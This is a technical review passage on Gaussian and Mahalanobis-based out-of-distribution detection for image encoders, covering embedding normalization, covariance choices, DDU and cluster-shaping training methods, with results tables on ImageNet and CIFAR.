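Unequal embedding lengths weaken the detector. Suppose two equally common classes in 1,000 dimensions are identical except that every embedding in the second is doubled. If the first has a variance of 1 in each direction, the second has a variance of 4, and the shared covariance has 2.5. Typical members then have a squared distance of about 400 in the first class and 1,600 in the second. A threshold that accepts 95% of all members is about 1,690, so an out-of-distribution input near the first class can have four times the squared distance of a typical member and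 still pass. Dividing each embedding by its length gives the two classes the same spread. Typical members of both then have a squared distance of about 1,000, and the threshold drops to about 1,070.

This also explains why Mahalanobis detectors often failed on 17 sets of easy synthetic images, such as plain black or single-colour pictures, published by Bitterwolf and colleagues. Such images produce weak activations and therefore short embeddings. A detector fails on a set if it accepts at least 10% of the images. By this criterion, SwinV2-B failed on 10 of the 17 sets before scaling and on none after. A ViT pretrained with CLIP went from 14 failures to none, but ConvNeXt-B, trained only on ImageNet-1K, went from 16 to 15.

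Embedding length alone is not a reliable OOD score. Noise images tend to have short embeddings, but on many of the encoders, NINCO's photographs had longer embeddings than ImageNet's.

### How much do the class variances differ?

To measure how badly a shared covariance fits, Müller and Hein express each class's covariance relative to the shared one:

$$A_k = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_k - \Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

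For a direction $u$ of length 1, $u^\top A_k u$ is the relative error of the shared variance. It is 0.5 if the class has 50% more variance in that direction than the shared covariance says, and −0.5 if it has 50% less. They average the square of this error over all directions, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(u^\top A_k u)^2\big] = \frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_k^2) + \operatorname{tr}(A_k)^2}{D(D+2)},$$

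and then average over the classes.

| Encoder | Original embeddings | Unit length |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, ImageNet-21k | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| DeiT3-B, ImageNet-21k | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, ImageNet-21k | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| EVA02-B, ImageNet-21k | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The square root of each figure is a typical relative error. It falls from 51% to 35% for SwinV2-B and stays at 22% for the augreg ViT. Sampling noise explains almost none of this error, since with 1,300 Gaussian examples per class it would add only about 0.0015 to each figure.

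However, the measure responds almost entirely to the overall size of a class's cloud and hardly at all to its shape. If $a_1, \dots, a_D$ are the eigenvalues of $A_k$, it equals

$$\frac{D}{D+2}\,\big(\text{average of } a_i\big)^2 + \frac{2}{D+2}\,\big(\text{average of } a_i^2\big).$$

At $D=1{,}024$ the second term has a weight of 0.002. A class with 50% more variance than the shared covariance in every direction therefore scores 0.25. A class with 50% more variance in half of the directions and 50% less in the other half scores only 0.0005, although it differs from the shared covariance by just as much in each direction. The fall from 0.26 to 0.12 therefore shows that scaling brings the classes' total variances closer together, but not whether their variance becomes more similarly distributed across directions.

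Müller and Hein also checked which ImageNet images the SwinV2-B detector wrongly rejects when its threshold accepts 95% of them. The rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and from 728 after. If the 2,500 rejections were spread at random over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they would come from about 920 classes. Scaling thus closed about a third of the gap, but some classes still account for much more than their share of false alarms.

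### Results on 44 encoders

Müller and Hein compared the scores on 44 public ImageNet classifiers, using the five OpenOOD datasets as OOD data. The table gives averages over these classifiers. Nearest-neighbour distance compares an embedding with individual training embeddings. ViM combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the embedding that lies outside the training data's main directions.

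| Score | FPR95, all five sets | FPR95, near | FPR95, far | AUROC, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% | 0.912 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 38.9% | 53.3% | 29.3% | 0.904 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 58.8% | 30.5% | 0.898 |
| ViM | 41.9% | 62.7% | 28.1% | 0.891 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% | 29.1% | 0.891 |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 69.5% | 35.1% | 0.866 |
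| Top softmax probability | 52.7% | 65.6% | 44.0% | 0.850 |
| Gaussian mixture, unit length ("GMN") | 56.3% | 65.3% | 50.3% | 0.862 |

Scaling improved the Mahalanobis score on 41 of the 44 encoders, and Mahalanobis++ was the best of all the methods tested on 30 of them. FPR95 fell by 7.6 points on average, or by 6.6 points without one ResNet-50, where it fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. That encoder was trained with a contrastive loss, which compares embeddings only by direction. On NINCO, the cleaner of the two near sets, the average FPR95 fell from 53.8% to 42.9%.

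The relative score partly corrects the same fault. On near-OOD data, it was 3.7 points better than the plain score before scaling and almost equal to it afterward. On far-OOD data, scaling improved the plain score by 6.1 points and the relative score by only 1.2. There is therefore little reason to subtract the background distance on ImageNet once the embeddings have unit length.

The improvement also appeared on smaller datasets. Average FPR95 fell from 52.5% to 44.1% across eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, and from 33.8% to 24.5% across five trained on CIFAR-10.

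### Encoders that did not gain

Two of the three exceptions are augreg ViTs. FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% on the base-size model and from 21.0% to 23.9% on the large one. Their embeddings already had nearly constant lengths, thin tails and similar class variances, so scaling had little to correct, and it discarded any information in the remaining differences in length.

A related model further supports this. It started from the same ImageNet-21k weights as the base-size augreg ViT, but its final training on ImageNet-1K used a different learning rate and different augmentations. It is slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its embedding lengths vary widely and its FPR95 before scaling was 54.2%. The last stage of training alone therefore made a 28.5-point difference. After scaling, this model's FPR95 fell to 38.2% and the gap shrank to 9.9 points, so length accounts for roughly two thirds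 of the difference between these two encoders.

The third exception, a ResNet-50, differs from the first two. Scaling lowered its FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD data but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD data. A ResNet-101 showed the same pattern, with FPR95 falling from 73.1% to 58.7% on near-OOD data and rising from 27.7% to 33.4% on far-OOD data. For these networks, the length of the embedding seems to help in recognising images that plainly differ from ImageNet, and dividing by it removes that information.

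### The mixture in the comparison

Müller and Hein define GMN, which has the worst FPR95 in the table, as the log probability under a Gaussian mixture fitted to unit-length embeddings. They cite Mukhoti and colleagues, whose mixture has a full covariance for each class, but *Mahalanobis++* does not specify the covariance type or the amount added to the diagonal. It also reports no results for a mixture fitted to the original embeddings.

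If GMN uses full per-class covariances, it should perform worst on embeddings with many dimensions, because each ImageNet class has at most 1,300 images from which to estimate its covariance. The results fit this prediction. GMN's FPR95 was higher than that of Mahalanobis++ by an average of 11 points on the seven encoders with 192 or 384 dimensions and 37 points on the four ResNets, which have 2,048 dimensions. The ResNets also differ from the small transformers in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

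Müller and Hein write that attempts to adapt mixtures to ImageNet as post hoc detectors have so far failed. That is fair for mixtures with full per-class covariances, but not for all mixtures. The diagonal models of Linderman and colleagues were competitive on ImageNet's near-OOD data. The Mahalanobis score is also in effect the density score of a mixture with a shared covariance, so Mahalanobis++, though not called a mixture, is the most successful one in the table.

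GMN's weakness is also mostly on far-OOD data, where it scores 15.2 points below nearest-neighbour distance. On near-OOD data it scores 4.2 points above. This is strange because near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect than far-OOD inputs such as textures and plants. It would be worth checking whether the log-determinants cause this, since they can make a foreign input near a tight class look normal.

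### Other properties that predict success

Length leaves much of the difference between encoders unexplained. Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the training embeddings that predict how well detection works on each encoder, and chose the product of two of them.

The first is local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data spread around a typical embedding. If the data fill an $m$-dimensional region evenly, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows as $r^m$. With $r_j$ the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

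$$m = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}, \qquad k = 50,$$

averaged over the dataset. In high dimensions nearly all neighbours are about equally far away, so the logarithms are close to zero and $m$ is large. An average logarithm of −0.05 gives $m=20$.

The second is the slope $s$ of a line fitted to the logarithms of the shared covariance's eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. A slope of −0.01 means that each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before, so the last of 768 directions has about 1/2,000 of the variance of the first.

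Encoders with a smaller product $m|s|$ had lower FPR95 under the plain, relative and class-free Mahalanobis distances. The slope plausibly matters because the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared Euclidean distance from the class mean multiplied by a factor that depends on direction, and this factor is large in directions where the variance is small. With a steep slope, two members of a class at the same Euclidean distance from its mean can get very different scores. This widens the spread of in-distribution scores and makes out-of-distribution inputs harder to distinguish.

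The per-direction results differ between encoders, so a simple rule for choosing directions may not work for all of them. Some encoders detected OOD inputs almost as well with a few high-variance directions as with all directions. But a ViT trained only on ImageNet-21k got its lowest FPR95 mainly from the low-variance directions, which methods like ReMaD remove.

### Partial scaling

Janiak and colleagues turn the choice between original and unit-length embeddings into a sliding scale:

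$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^{\beta}}.$$

The embedding's direction stays the same, and its length changes from $r$ to $r^{1-\beta}$. Lengths are unchanged at $\beta=0$ and all become 1 at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.5$, lengths of 100 and 400 become 10 and 20, so a fourfold difference becomes twofold. Negative values of $\beta$ increase the relative differences, and values above 1 make the longest embeddings the shortest.

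The best $\beta$ varied widely between encoders and OOD datasets. To choose it without OOD data, Janiak and colleagues compute $m|s|$ for values of $\beta$ between −2 and 2 and take the most pronounced turning point inside that range. For most encoders this is a maximum, even though a *smaller* product goes with better detection when encoders are compared. They acknowledge that the trend between encoders need not hold within one, but then the product helps more to locate a good $\beta$ than to explain why it works. A fitted formula with $m$, $s$ and the curvature of the spectrum also tracked the spread of the log scores only moderately as $\beta$ changed, with a median rank correlation of 0.54.

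The gains are small. Over 21 encoders and the five OpenOOD datasets, the average FPR95 of the plain score was 40.4% on original embeddings, 37.6% at unit length and 37.2% with the chosen $\beta$. For the relative score, the averages were 38.3%, 37.5% and 37.3%. The method helps mainly on encoders that unit length harms. For the two augreg ViTs that Müller and Hein had found to be exceptions, FPR95 rose at unit length here as well, from 35.7% to 38.7% and from 25.3% to 28.2%, and the chosen $\beta$ returned it to 35.8% and 25.3%. On a large EVA02 model, however, the chosen $\beta$ gave 40.2%, which was worse than both the original embeddings (37.0%) and unit length (37.8%).

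Scaling embeddings to unit length improved results by 2.8 points in this study and 7.6 in the earlier one. Part of the difference comes from the choice of encoders, since this study included no SwinV2, ConvNeXt or ResNet models. But results also differ for identical networks. For the same large EVA02 checkpoint, Müller and Hein report an accuracy of 90.1% and a Mahalanobis FPR95 of 19.7%, while Janiak and colleagues report 84.8% and 37.0%. The large accuracy gap suggests that the two groups prepared the images differently, for instance in how they resized them or normalised the pixels. Such differences can evidently affect results more than the refinements being tested.

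### Adjusting the covariance for each input

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, keep the embeddings at unit length and change the covariance instead. They argue that unusual training images stretch the shared covariance in some directions, so foreign inputs that lie in those directions look too normal. Their detector therefore computes a new covariance for every input:

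1. Scale the input's embedding $f$ to unit length.
2. Keep only the part $f_r$ that lies in the directions where the classes vary least.
3. Subtract $f_r f_r^\top$ from the shared covariance $\Sigma$.
4. Compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean with the result.

The restriction in the second step protects the main directions of variation, which carry most of the information about the classes.

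Less variance in a direction should mean a larger distance along it, which is the effect Guo and colleagues intend. Their own algebra shows that this happens only under a condition. With $\delta = f - \mu_k$ and $p = f_r^\top\Sigma^{-1}f_r$,

$$\delta^\top(\Sigma - f_rf_r^\top)^{-1}\delta = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta + \frac{(\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}f_r)^2}{1-p}.$$

Guo and colleagues found $p$ to be far above 1 on ImageNet, and their guarantee that the distance stays positive relies on that. The last term is then negative, so the adjustment reduces the distance, whereas it would increase the distance if $p$ were below 1. For large $p$, the adjustment removes nearly all of the deviation along $f_r$. The remaining deviation in the low-variance directions depends on the angle between the input and the class mean, and hardly on how far out the input lies.

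Suppose two low-variance directions are each scaled to a variance of 1, and the class mean is at (10, 0). An input at (10, 5) has a squared distance from the mean of 25 before the adjustment and 20 after it. For an input at (20, 4), the squared distance falls from 116 to 3.6, because the input points in almost the same direction as the mean. The method therefore seems to remove length a second time, but only in the directions where the classes vary least.

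The first row of the table gives FPR95 from the main comparison, and the other rows give FPR95 from tests of the method's parts. DenseNet is the encoder for both CIFAR datasets.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ViT | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, original embeddings | 47.6% | 58.1% | 27.1% | 80.6% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 18.9% | 35.8% | 33.2% | 60.4% |
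| Adjusted in all directions | 16.4% | 30.2% | 27.1% | 60.5% |
| Adjusted in low-variance directions only | 14.6% | 30.0% | 26.9% | 51.8% |

Scaling to unit length brings most of the improvement on three of the four encoders. It is hard to tell how much the adjustment itself contributes, because the unit-length row appears to use the covariance of all the data, including the distances between classes, while the last two rows use the covariance within classes. The table has no row for Mahalanobis++, which would combine unit length with the within-class covariance and no adjustment. On ResNet-50, restricting the adjustment to the low-variance directions clearly helped, with a drop of 8.7 points.

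The full method averaged an FPR95 of 49.7% over four ImageNet encoders, compared with 58.4% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score, but ResNet-50 accounted for more than four fifths of that improvement. On DINO, an encoder trained without labels, FPR95 fell only from 39.3% to 38.2%. The computation adds little to the running time. Scoring 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 236 seconds instead of 222, and nearly all of that time was spent computing the embeddings. The formula above would avoid inverting a matrix for every input.

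### Does scaling do the work of per-class covariances?

Doubling the length of every embedding in a class quadruples the class's variance in every direction. Some of the difference between class covariances therefore comes from embedding length, and scaling the embeddings to the same length removes it. Scaling cut the deviation of the class variances by between 22% and 54% in ten of the eleven encoders that Müller and Hein measured, the exception being the augreg ViT.

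Scaling adjusts each class by a single number rather than a matrix, much like the per-class scale factor in Linderman and colleagues' coupled diagonal model. It cannot make two classes match if their clouds of embeddings are elongated in different directions.

Dividing each embedding by its own length removes differences in length within a class. A per-class covariance cannot fully account for these differences, because a class that mixes long and short embeddings has heavier tails than any single Gaussian. On SwinV2-B and DeiT3, the distribution of embeddings around their class means was visibly closer to a Gaussian after scaling.

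On NINCO, neither scaling embeddings to unit length nor using a shared full covariance helps much without the other. Müller and Hein tested a cosine score, the largest cosine between an input's embedding and one vector per class. For unit-length vectors, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so this score ranks inputs as a shared spherical covariance would. Its FPR95 averages about 53% over the 44 encoders, almost the same as the Mahalanobis score on unscaled embeddings, compared with 42.9% for Mahalanobis++, which uses both the scaling and the full covariance. ResNet-50 may be an exception, because Guo and colleagues found that plain Euclidean distance on its unit-length embeddings had an FPR95 of 46.2%, better than the 51.8% of their full method.

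It is less certain whether separate covariances still help once embeddings are scaled to unit length. On the unbalanced CIFAR data of Peng and colleagues, a shared covariance usually did better than per-class ones after this scaling, and GMN's poor results on ImageNet are further evidence against separate covariances. But in both cases many classes had too few images for a full covariance, so estimation error could have hidden a real benefit. A cleaner test would fit the coupled diagonal model to unit-length embeddings. If length is the main reason that classes differ in overall variance, the model's scale factors should all be close to 1.

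## Can an encoder be trained so that Gaussian scores work better?

Scaling embeddings to unit length corrects a fault in an existing encoder, but it cannot undo feature collapse, in which the encoder maps out-of-distribution inputs to embeddings typical of the training data. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the training classes differ only in the first, and the encoder learns to output only the first. An input with an ordinary first coordinate and a very unusual second one then gets the same embedding as a class member. Because the score depends only on the embedding, both inputs get the same score under any covariance.

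The fix has to come from training. Some methods make the encoder preserve distances between inputs, and others shape the class clusters.

### Keeping different inputs apart

Mukhoti and colleagues describe the goal as a two-sided condition on the encoder $f$. For all inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; \|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\| \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1,x_2),$$

where $d$ is a distance between inputs and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The lower bound (sensitivity) rules out feature collapse, since two different inputs cannot share an embedding. The upper bound (smoothness) stops a small change in the input from moving the embedding a long way, which would hurt generalisation.

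Residual connections help with the lower bound. A residual block adds its input to its output, so it computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ never stretches a difference by more than a factor $c$ below 1, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-c)\,\|x_1-x_2\| \;\le\; \|x_1+g(x_1)-x_2-g(x_2)\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x_1-x_2\|.$$

Spectral normalization limits how much a weight matrix can stretch a vector. The maximum stretch is the matrix's largest singular value. After each training step, the method estimates this value and scales the matrix down if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit.

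These bounds are weak in practice. With $c=0.5$, the twelve blocks of a Wide ResNet-28-10 could still shrink a difference to about 1/4,000 of its size. In one experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues chose a limit of 3 by cross-validation, which allows $c$ to exceed 1, and then there is no lower bound. The condition also cannot hold exactly for their CIFAR networks, because no continuous map from 3,072 pixel values to 640 coordinates gives every input a different output. Normalization can therefore only encourage the encoder to keep realistic out-of-distribution images away from in-distribution ones.

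It is also unclear which input distance the encoder should preserve. An encoder that preserved pixel distance would lose much of the advantage of embeddings.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which Mukhoti and colleagues released in 2021 and published in 2023, combines this kind of training with a full-covariance Gaussian for each class. The network trains on the usual label loss, with spectral normalization and two small changes to the ResNet design. Where the network reduces the image size, DDU's shortcut averages all four pixels in each two-by-two patch, while a standard ResNet's uses only one. DDU also replaces ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with a version that multiplies them by 0.01, so they still affect the embedding.

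DDU was designed to match deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, using only the compute of a single network. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, DDU had an AUROC of 0.979 on SVHN and 0.913 on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of five networks, scored by the entropy of its averaged prediction, had 0.977 and 0.921. DDU also beat two earlier single-network methods with special output layers, DUQ (0.937 and 0.859) and SNGP (0.940 and 0.911).

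In an experiment with handwritten digits, the density score depended strongly on the encoder. The training set mixed ordinary digits with ambiguous ones, such as shapes between a 4 and a 9, and the OOD images showed clothing. The density score had an AUROC of 0.714 on LeNet, a small early network, 0.890 on VGG-16, which has no residual connections, and 0.999 on a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization. Softmax entropy had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.85 on all three, because it is high for ambiguous digits as well as for clothing.

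On the ResNet-18, the densities of digits and clothing hardly overlapped, so the encoder can have mapped few if any clothing images to the same embeddings as digits. The densities did overlap on LeNet, but this does not prove collapse, since different embeddings can have the same density.

### How much comes from normalization?

DDU changes both the training and the score. Mukhoti and colleagues tested the two changes separately on CIFAR. The AUROCs below are averages over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

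| Encoder | Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| Wide ResNet | Density | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| Wide ResNet, normalized | Softmax entropy | 0.941 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.854 | 0.826 |
| Wide ResNet, normalized | Density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
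| VGG-16 | Softmax entropy | 0.858 | 0.825 | 0.831 | 0.767 | 0.764 |
| VGG-16 | Density | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.757 | 0.743 |
| VGG-16, normalized | Softmax entropy | 0.875 | 0.827 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.766 |
| VGG-16, normalized | Density | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

For the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most of the gain on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet comes from the density score. Switching to the density score without normalization adds 0.016 on CIFAR-100 and 0.022 on Tiny ImageNet, and normalization then adds another 0.004 and 0.005. On SVHN, each change adds about 0.017.

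When the encoder is trained on CIFAR-100, the density score's advantage over softmax entropy depends on normalization. Without normalization, the density score is much better on SVHN but worse on Tiny ImageNet. Normalization improves the density score by 0.050 on Tiny ImageNet and leaves it unchanged on SVHN. It also improves softmax entropy by 0.080 on SVHN, so the density score has only a small advantage on a normalized encoder.

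Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that sensitivity, which they attribute to the residual connections, probably matters more than smoothness, but their evidence is thin. VGG-16 differs from the Wide ResNet in much more than its lack of residual connections, and it classifies CIFAR-10 less accurately (93.6% against 96.0%). On CIFAR-10, switching from softmax entropy to density helps VGG-16 more than it helps the Wide ResNet, which is hard to explain if feature collapse ruins the density on VGG-16. A better test would remove the residual connections from an otherwise identical network. They removed them only on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, where the network without residual connections also lacked normalization.

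Their own unnormalized Wide ResNet reached an AUROC of 0.961 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while an earlier density method reached only 0.74 with an unconstrained ResNet. They suggest feature collapse as a possible reason for the lower score, but the 0.961 result shows that lack of normalization cannot be the main reason.

### DDU on ImageNet

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU with ImageNet as training data and ImageNet-O as OOD data. ImageNet-O consists of photographs of objects outside the training classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 classifier labels them with high confidence, so softmax-based scores do badly on it.

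| Encoder | Softmax entropy | DDU | Three-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.555 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 0.504 | 0.632 | 0.580 |
| VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.566 |

The ensemble's score here is the disagreement among its members, which worked better than the entropy of their average prediction. DDU did best on both residual networks, but an AUROC of 0.594 is still poor.

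A 2026 replication on other test sets, the benchmark that accompanies *probly*, is less favourable to DDU. It compared 23 methods, averaging each over three runs. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, DDU again matched an ensemble, this time of ten networks. Its AUROC was 0.899 on near-OOD data and 0.935 on far-OOD data, compared with 0.901 and 0.928 for the ensemble and 0.872 and 0.912 for a plain network. Other measures of disagreement within an ensemble scored higher, up to 0.918 and 0.952.

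With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, DDU scored 0.798 on far-OOD data, slightly above the plain network's 0.779. On near-OOD data it scored 0.681, far below the plain network's 0.777. Linderman and colleagues saw a similar drop on near-OOD data when they gave each ImageNet class its own full covariance on a vision transformer.

The most likely cause is too little data per class, since a ResNet-50 embedding has more dimensions than any ImageNet class has training images. Separating out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones does not help if the detector cannot estimate where the in-distribution embeddings lie. The *probly* networks also started from standard ImageNet weights and trained for only 20 more epochs, which may be too few for normalization to reshape the embeddings.

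Besides spectral normalization, another proposed way to prevent feature collapse is to add trainable prototypes to the latent space. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) takes this approach and reports overcoming collapse with a looser distance constraint.

### Training classes to be spherical

Other methods change the training so that the classes suit a particular Gaussian model. *Variational- and metric-based deep latent space for out-of-distribution detection* (Dinari and Freifeld, 2022) addresses two problems with per-class Gaussian scores. Embeddings are often far from Gaussian, and many OOD inputs land well inside the Gaussians of known classes. The method trains a new latent space on top of an existing network so that each class forms a nearly spherical cluster far from the other clusters and from the origin.

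The loss has three parts:

- A Kullback-Leibler term measures how far the distribution of a class's embeddings is from a target Gaussian. If the encoder outputs a mean $m$ and variances $s_i^2$ for an input, and the target has mean $\mu_k$ and variance 1 in every direction, the usual form is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\left[(m_i-\mu_{k,i})^2 + s_i^2 - 1 - \log s_i^2\right]$. It penalises deviations equally in all directions, which pushes the class towards a sphere.
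- A triplet term compares an input with one member of its own class and one of another. It is positive unless the member of its own class is closer by some margin.
- A distancing term pushes the classes further away from each other.

Keeping the origin free is useful because foreign inputs with short embeddings, such as plain black images, then lie far from every class.

Ordinary training already produces part of this arrangement. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2025) finds that in-distribution embeddings, after appropriate centring, cluster around the classifier's weight vectors and tend to spread out at equal angles. This leaves the centre relatively empty.

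The training aims for spherical clusters, but the detector does not assume them. According to a summary by appliedAI (2022), a German AI organisation, the method collects activations from three layers and the final one, then fits a Gaussian to each class whose variance can differ between directions. It also weights the likelihoods by how well a second model reconstructs the network's activations, which reduces false alarms. Dinari and Freifeld reported the best results of the time on popular benchmarks without using OOD data for training or tuning. Because the method has many parts, it is hard to tell from its overall results how much the spherical clusters contributed.

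### Several Gaussians within a class

A class can also fail to be Gaussian because it has several separate clusters. Suppose half of a class lies around −5 on a line and half around 5, each with variance 1. A single Gaussian fitted to the class has mean 0 and variance 26, so the empty midpoint has a squared distance of 0 and is scored as more normal than any real member. With one Gaussian per cluster, the midpoint's squared distance is 25. In higher dimensions, a full covariance cannot fix this because a Gaussian always peaks at its mean.

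*Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation Using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (Venkataramanan et al., 2023) describes a training method that finds classes whose embeddings are not Gaussian and splits each into several new classes that are approximately Gaussian. A self-supervised objective, which needs no labels for the new classes, trains the encoder to separate them. The detector then uses Mahalanobis distance. The paper reported state-of-the-art detection on standard benchmarks and applied the method to classifying microorganisms.

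Training the encoder with the new classes may be essential. Ahuja and colleagues fitted several Gaussians per class to encoders that were already trained and saw no consistent gain over one Gaussian per class. Splitting a class also leaves fewer examples for estimating each covariance.

### A full covariance in groups of coordinates

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Visual Categories Modeling*, train an encoder together with a model of each class's shape. For ImageNet, they project the 2,048 coordinates of a ResNet-50 embedding to 8,192 "attributes" and divide these into 32 groups of 256. Within each group, a softmax turns the attributes into a distribution $a_i$, and every class $c$ has a learned centre $\mu_i^c$. The loss is

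$$L = L_{\text{KD}} + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{32} \mathrm{KL}(a_i\,\|\,\mu_i^c) + \beta\sum_{i=1}^{32} w_i^c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_i^c\,\|\,a_i).$$

The first term is self-distillation, in which a network learns to match a slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of the same image. The other two terms pull together each image's attributes and its class's centres. The weights $w_i^c$ reflect how important each group is to the class.

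After training, Li and colleagues compute a mean and a full covariance for every class in every group. They call the result a Gaussian mixture for each class, but each Gaussian covers different coordinates, and the score adds up weighted Mahalanobis distances:

$$S(x) = \min_c \sum_{i=1}^{32} w_i^c\,(a_i-\mu_i^c)^\top(\Sigma_i^c)^{-1}(a_i-\mu_i^c).$$

This equals a single Mahalanobis distance per class with a block-diagonal covariance whose block $i$ is $\Sigma_i^c/w_i^c$. This covariance keeps correlations within groups and drops those between groups. Li and colleagues leave out the log-determinants because of numerical overflow.

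Grouping the attributes into blocks makes it possible to estimate the covariances. A full covariance over 8,192 attributes has about 34 million parameters per class, and an estimate from 1,300 images can't be inverted. The blocks have about one million parameters per class in total, and each block has five images per dimension. For Gaussian data, estimation error would then inflate the squared distances of new class members by about 25%. The covariances for a thousand classes still take up about 8 gigabytes in single precision, and Li and colleagues say the method's main limitation is slow inference.

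They tested the method with 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes as training data. Its FPR95 averaged 22.0% over four OOD sets, compared with 45.2% for an energy score and 78.3% for the Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues, both on a conventionally trained ResNet-50. On Textures, however, Lee and colleagues' method was better, at 20.0% against 29.2%.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without self-distillation and got an average FPR95 of 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for the best alternative. On photographs of scenes, their FPR95 was 1.0%, while four other methods had between 23% and 52%. Such a large improvement needs independent confirmation, especially since Li and colleagues tuned the settings "according to the experimental results" without specifying which data they used.

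Their most useful comparison for the choice of covariance keeps the encoder fixed and changes only the score:

| Score on the same encoder | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the class means | 66.4% | 0.841 |
| Trained linear layer | 36.8% | 0.866 |
| Mahalanobis distance with full covariance in each group | 22.0% | 0.927 |

The loss pulled every image towards its class's centres, but similarity to those centres was a poor OOD score, so the remaining spread around them evidently carried much of the useful information. A spherical Gaussian on the same encoder might have done better than the cosine score, because cosine similarity ignores the embedding's length.

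### Unit length during training

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make a much smaller change. They scale embeddings to unit length inside the network during training, whereas Müller and Hein apply the scaling post hoc. The class probabilities become

$$p(k \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(w_k^\top \frac{z}{\|z\|} + b_k\right).$$

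In an ordinary classifier, the network can keep lowering its loss on a correctly labelled image by making the embedding longer. With this scaling, length has no effect on the loss, so the embedding has to turn towards the right weight vector instead. This encourages neural collapse, in which each class's training embeddings draw together. (Despite the similar name, feature collapse is a different phenomenon.)

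The method keeps the usual label loss and leaves the choice of covariance open. Its main attraction is shorter training. A follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023), reports competitive results after 60 epochs for a ResNet-18 and 100 for a ResNet-50, while Mukhoti and colleagues trained their CIFAR baselines for 350.

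*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that stronger neural collapse in a layer improves OOD detection but weakens generalisation to new data, while weaker collapse does the reverse. It concludes that a single latent space cannot do both well, and proposes controlling the degree of collapse. An encoder trained for tight clusters may therefore be a poor starting point for classes added later.

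### Should training simplify the clusters or preserve their shape?

Training an encoder to produce spherical clusters reduces the data needed to estimate the covariance, because a shared spherical covariance has only one parameter. But training cannot control where the encoder places unseen classes, as Liu and colleagues argued for few-shot tasks.

Pulling a class together also tends to make the encoder less sensitive to differences between inputs. The triplet loss trains it to ignore features that vary within a class, while the lower distance bound requires it to keep members of the class apart. If an OOD input differs from a class only in such a feature, tighter clusters make it harder to detect. Tighter clusters have still helped in most published tests, perhaps because OOD images in benchmarks usually differ from the training classes in many ways.

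Preserving the clusters' shape avoids this loss of information but requires enough data to estimate that shape. DDU does well with 5,000 images per class but struggles on ImageNet, and Li and colleagues need the block structure to keep their covariances manageable. A third option is to train the encoder through the Gaussian density itself, as Iwata and Kumagai did for few-shot tasks, so that the encoder can adapt to errors in the covariance estimate.

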